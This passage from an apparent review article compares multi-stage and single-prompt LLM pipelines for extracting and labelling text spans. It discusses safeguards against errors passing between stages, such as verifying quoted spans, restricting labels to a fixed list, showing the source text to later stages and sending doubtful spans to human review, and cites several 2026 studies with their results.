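The first row shows a net gain of 13 cases, but each of the others shows a net gain of only three. Even if the program broke no correct answers, a difference this large would occur by chance one time in four under McNemar's test. These were also the two tasks with the clearest multi-part rules. A program has an advantage when the label follows from a list of conditions, because it checks every one. Few labels are like that, and a program cannot detect that an extracted fact is wrong.

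*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger relative gain on a harder task, in which a model must identify whom a hateful text attacks, quote the words that express the attack, and label it. The system divides the text into segments, uses three differently worded prompts to generate candidate answers for each segment, and then selects among them. With this system, GPT-5.4 scored 15.8 out of 100 on English texts for getting all three parts exactly right, compared with 8.2 when one prompt combined the perspectives of all three. Running one generic prompt three times scored 7.4, so the extra calls alone did not produce the gain.

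Selecting among proposals is a kind of review, and removing this step lowered Qwen3-14B's average score by about one point in both English and Chinese. The selecting step could compare competing answers, whereas the reviewer in the web-traffic study had only one set of annotations to inspect. More steps did not always raise scores. An existing step-by-step method that Lyu and colleagues adapted to the task averaged 24.6 with GPT-5.4 on Chinese texts, compared with 37.6 for a single prompt with examples.

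### What safeguards can catch

Developers can also keep the two stages and add safeguards between them. The table shows which first-stage errors each safeguard can catch.

| Safeguard | Invented span | Mislabelled span | Omitted span | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject spans absent from the source | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Restrict labels to a fixed list | No | Only if the label is not on the list | No | No |
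| Show the source text to the second stage | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Send doubtful spans to a person | If flagged | If flagged | No | If flagged |

Checking that each quoted span appears word for word in the source takes little compute and reliably catches invented text, but it doesn't catch real quotations that are mislabelled. It would have stopped very few of the false reports in the study of African American English by De Timmerman and colleagues, because nearly all of them quoted real words. Lyu and colleagues required each quotation to appear in the text, and their main remaining error was quotations that included too much. When a span fails the check, asking the model to quote again is safer than deleting the span, because it may be a faithful paraphrase that is still usable.

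Models sometimes give answers outside the list of allowed labels. In the fallacy study, 4% to 5% of answers to single prompts were either a fallacy outside the list or a verdict of no fallacy, and the rate was about 12% for the scheme that extracted premises. Restricting the output to a fixed list prevents unusable answers, but the model can still choose the wrong label. Nagar and colleagues forced their models to produce valid spans and labels, and the entity scores were still very low. The list must also contain the right label, and the candidate codes in Born and colleagues' study may often have lacked it.

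Cory and Küpper replace an invalid label with the most similar valid one if the two are close enough. This corrects small differences in wording, such as "E-mail" for "Email", but it could also replace an invalid label with a valid but wrong one. Both versions of their system included this step, so their comparison does not show how much it helped.

**Keeping the source text visible** is the safeguard with the strongest experimental support, although the experiment used mathematics problems. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four-stage pipelines with and without the original problem in the later prompts. The table gives accuracy on 200 problems.

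| Model | Later stages see only the previous output | Later stages also see the problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Showing the problem again recovered much of the lost accuracy. On a second set of problems, the researchers blanked out nearly all the words but kept the layout. This recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the benefit came from the content and not from a longer prompt. The single call was still more accurate in every row, so for these models, splitting the problem reduced accuracy even when every stage could see it.

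Much of the loss came from what the first stage left out. In a three-stage version, Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points when the later stages didn't see the original problem and the first stage listed only the quantities and the question. The loss fell to 7.0 points when the instructions also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Similarly, the first stage for a clinical note would pass on "Father had diabetes" and not just "diabetes". A developer who can't include the whole note in the second call should at least have the first call return the words around each extracted term.

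Bu and colleagues also found that the problem text helped most when it was given to a stage after the one that dropped information. Giving it to the stage before the loss slightly lowered accuracy on all seven models. In a two-stage prompt, the text therefore belongs in the second call, although a model that misreads "Father had diabetes" once may misread it again.

Correcting an error before the next stage can work well. *The Hallucination Snowball* showed this with checks at each handoff, but those checks had reference values to compare with. For an ordinary document, a person would have to supply the knowledge those values provided. Cory and Küpper recommend human review of ambiguous messages but did not test it.

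It is difficult to decide which cases are doubtful. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) recommends measuring confidence in a label by the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens. That measure would miss mistakes the model makes confidently, and a high probability for the final label may only mean that the label fits a wrong extraction.

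Disagreement between prompts could also help a developer choose which segments a person should review. Lyu and colleagues' system starts an extra round of review when its proposals conflict strongly, and it did so for 982 of about 1,500 English segments. A developer who sent all of those to a person would save only about a third of the reading. Reviewers who see only flagged spans would also miss omissions, because a span the model never reported cannot be flagged. Someone has to read the source text to find omissions, at least for a random sample of documents.
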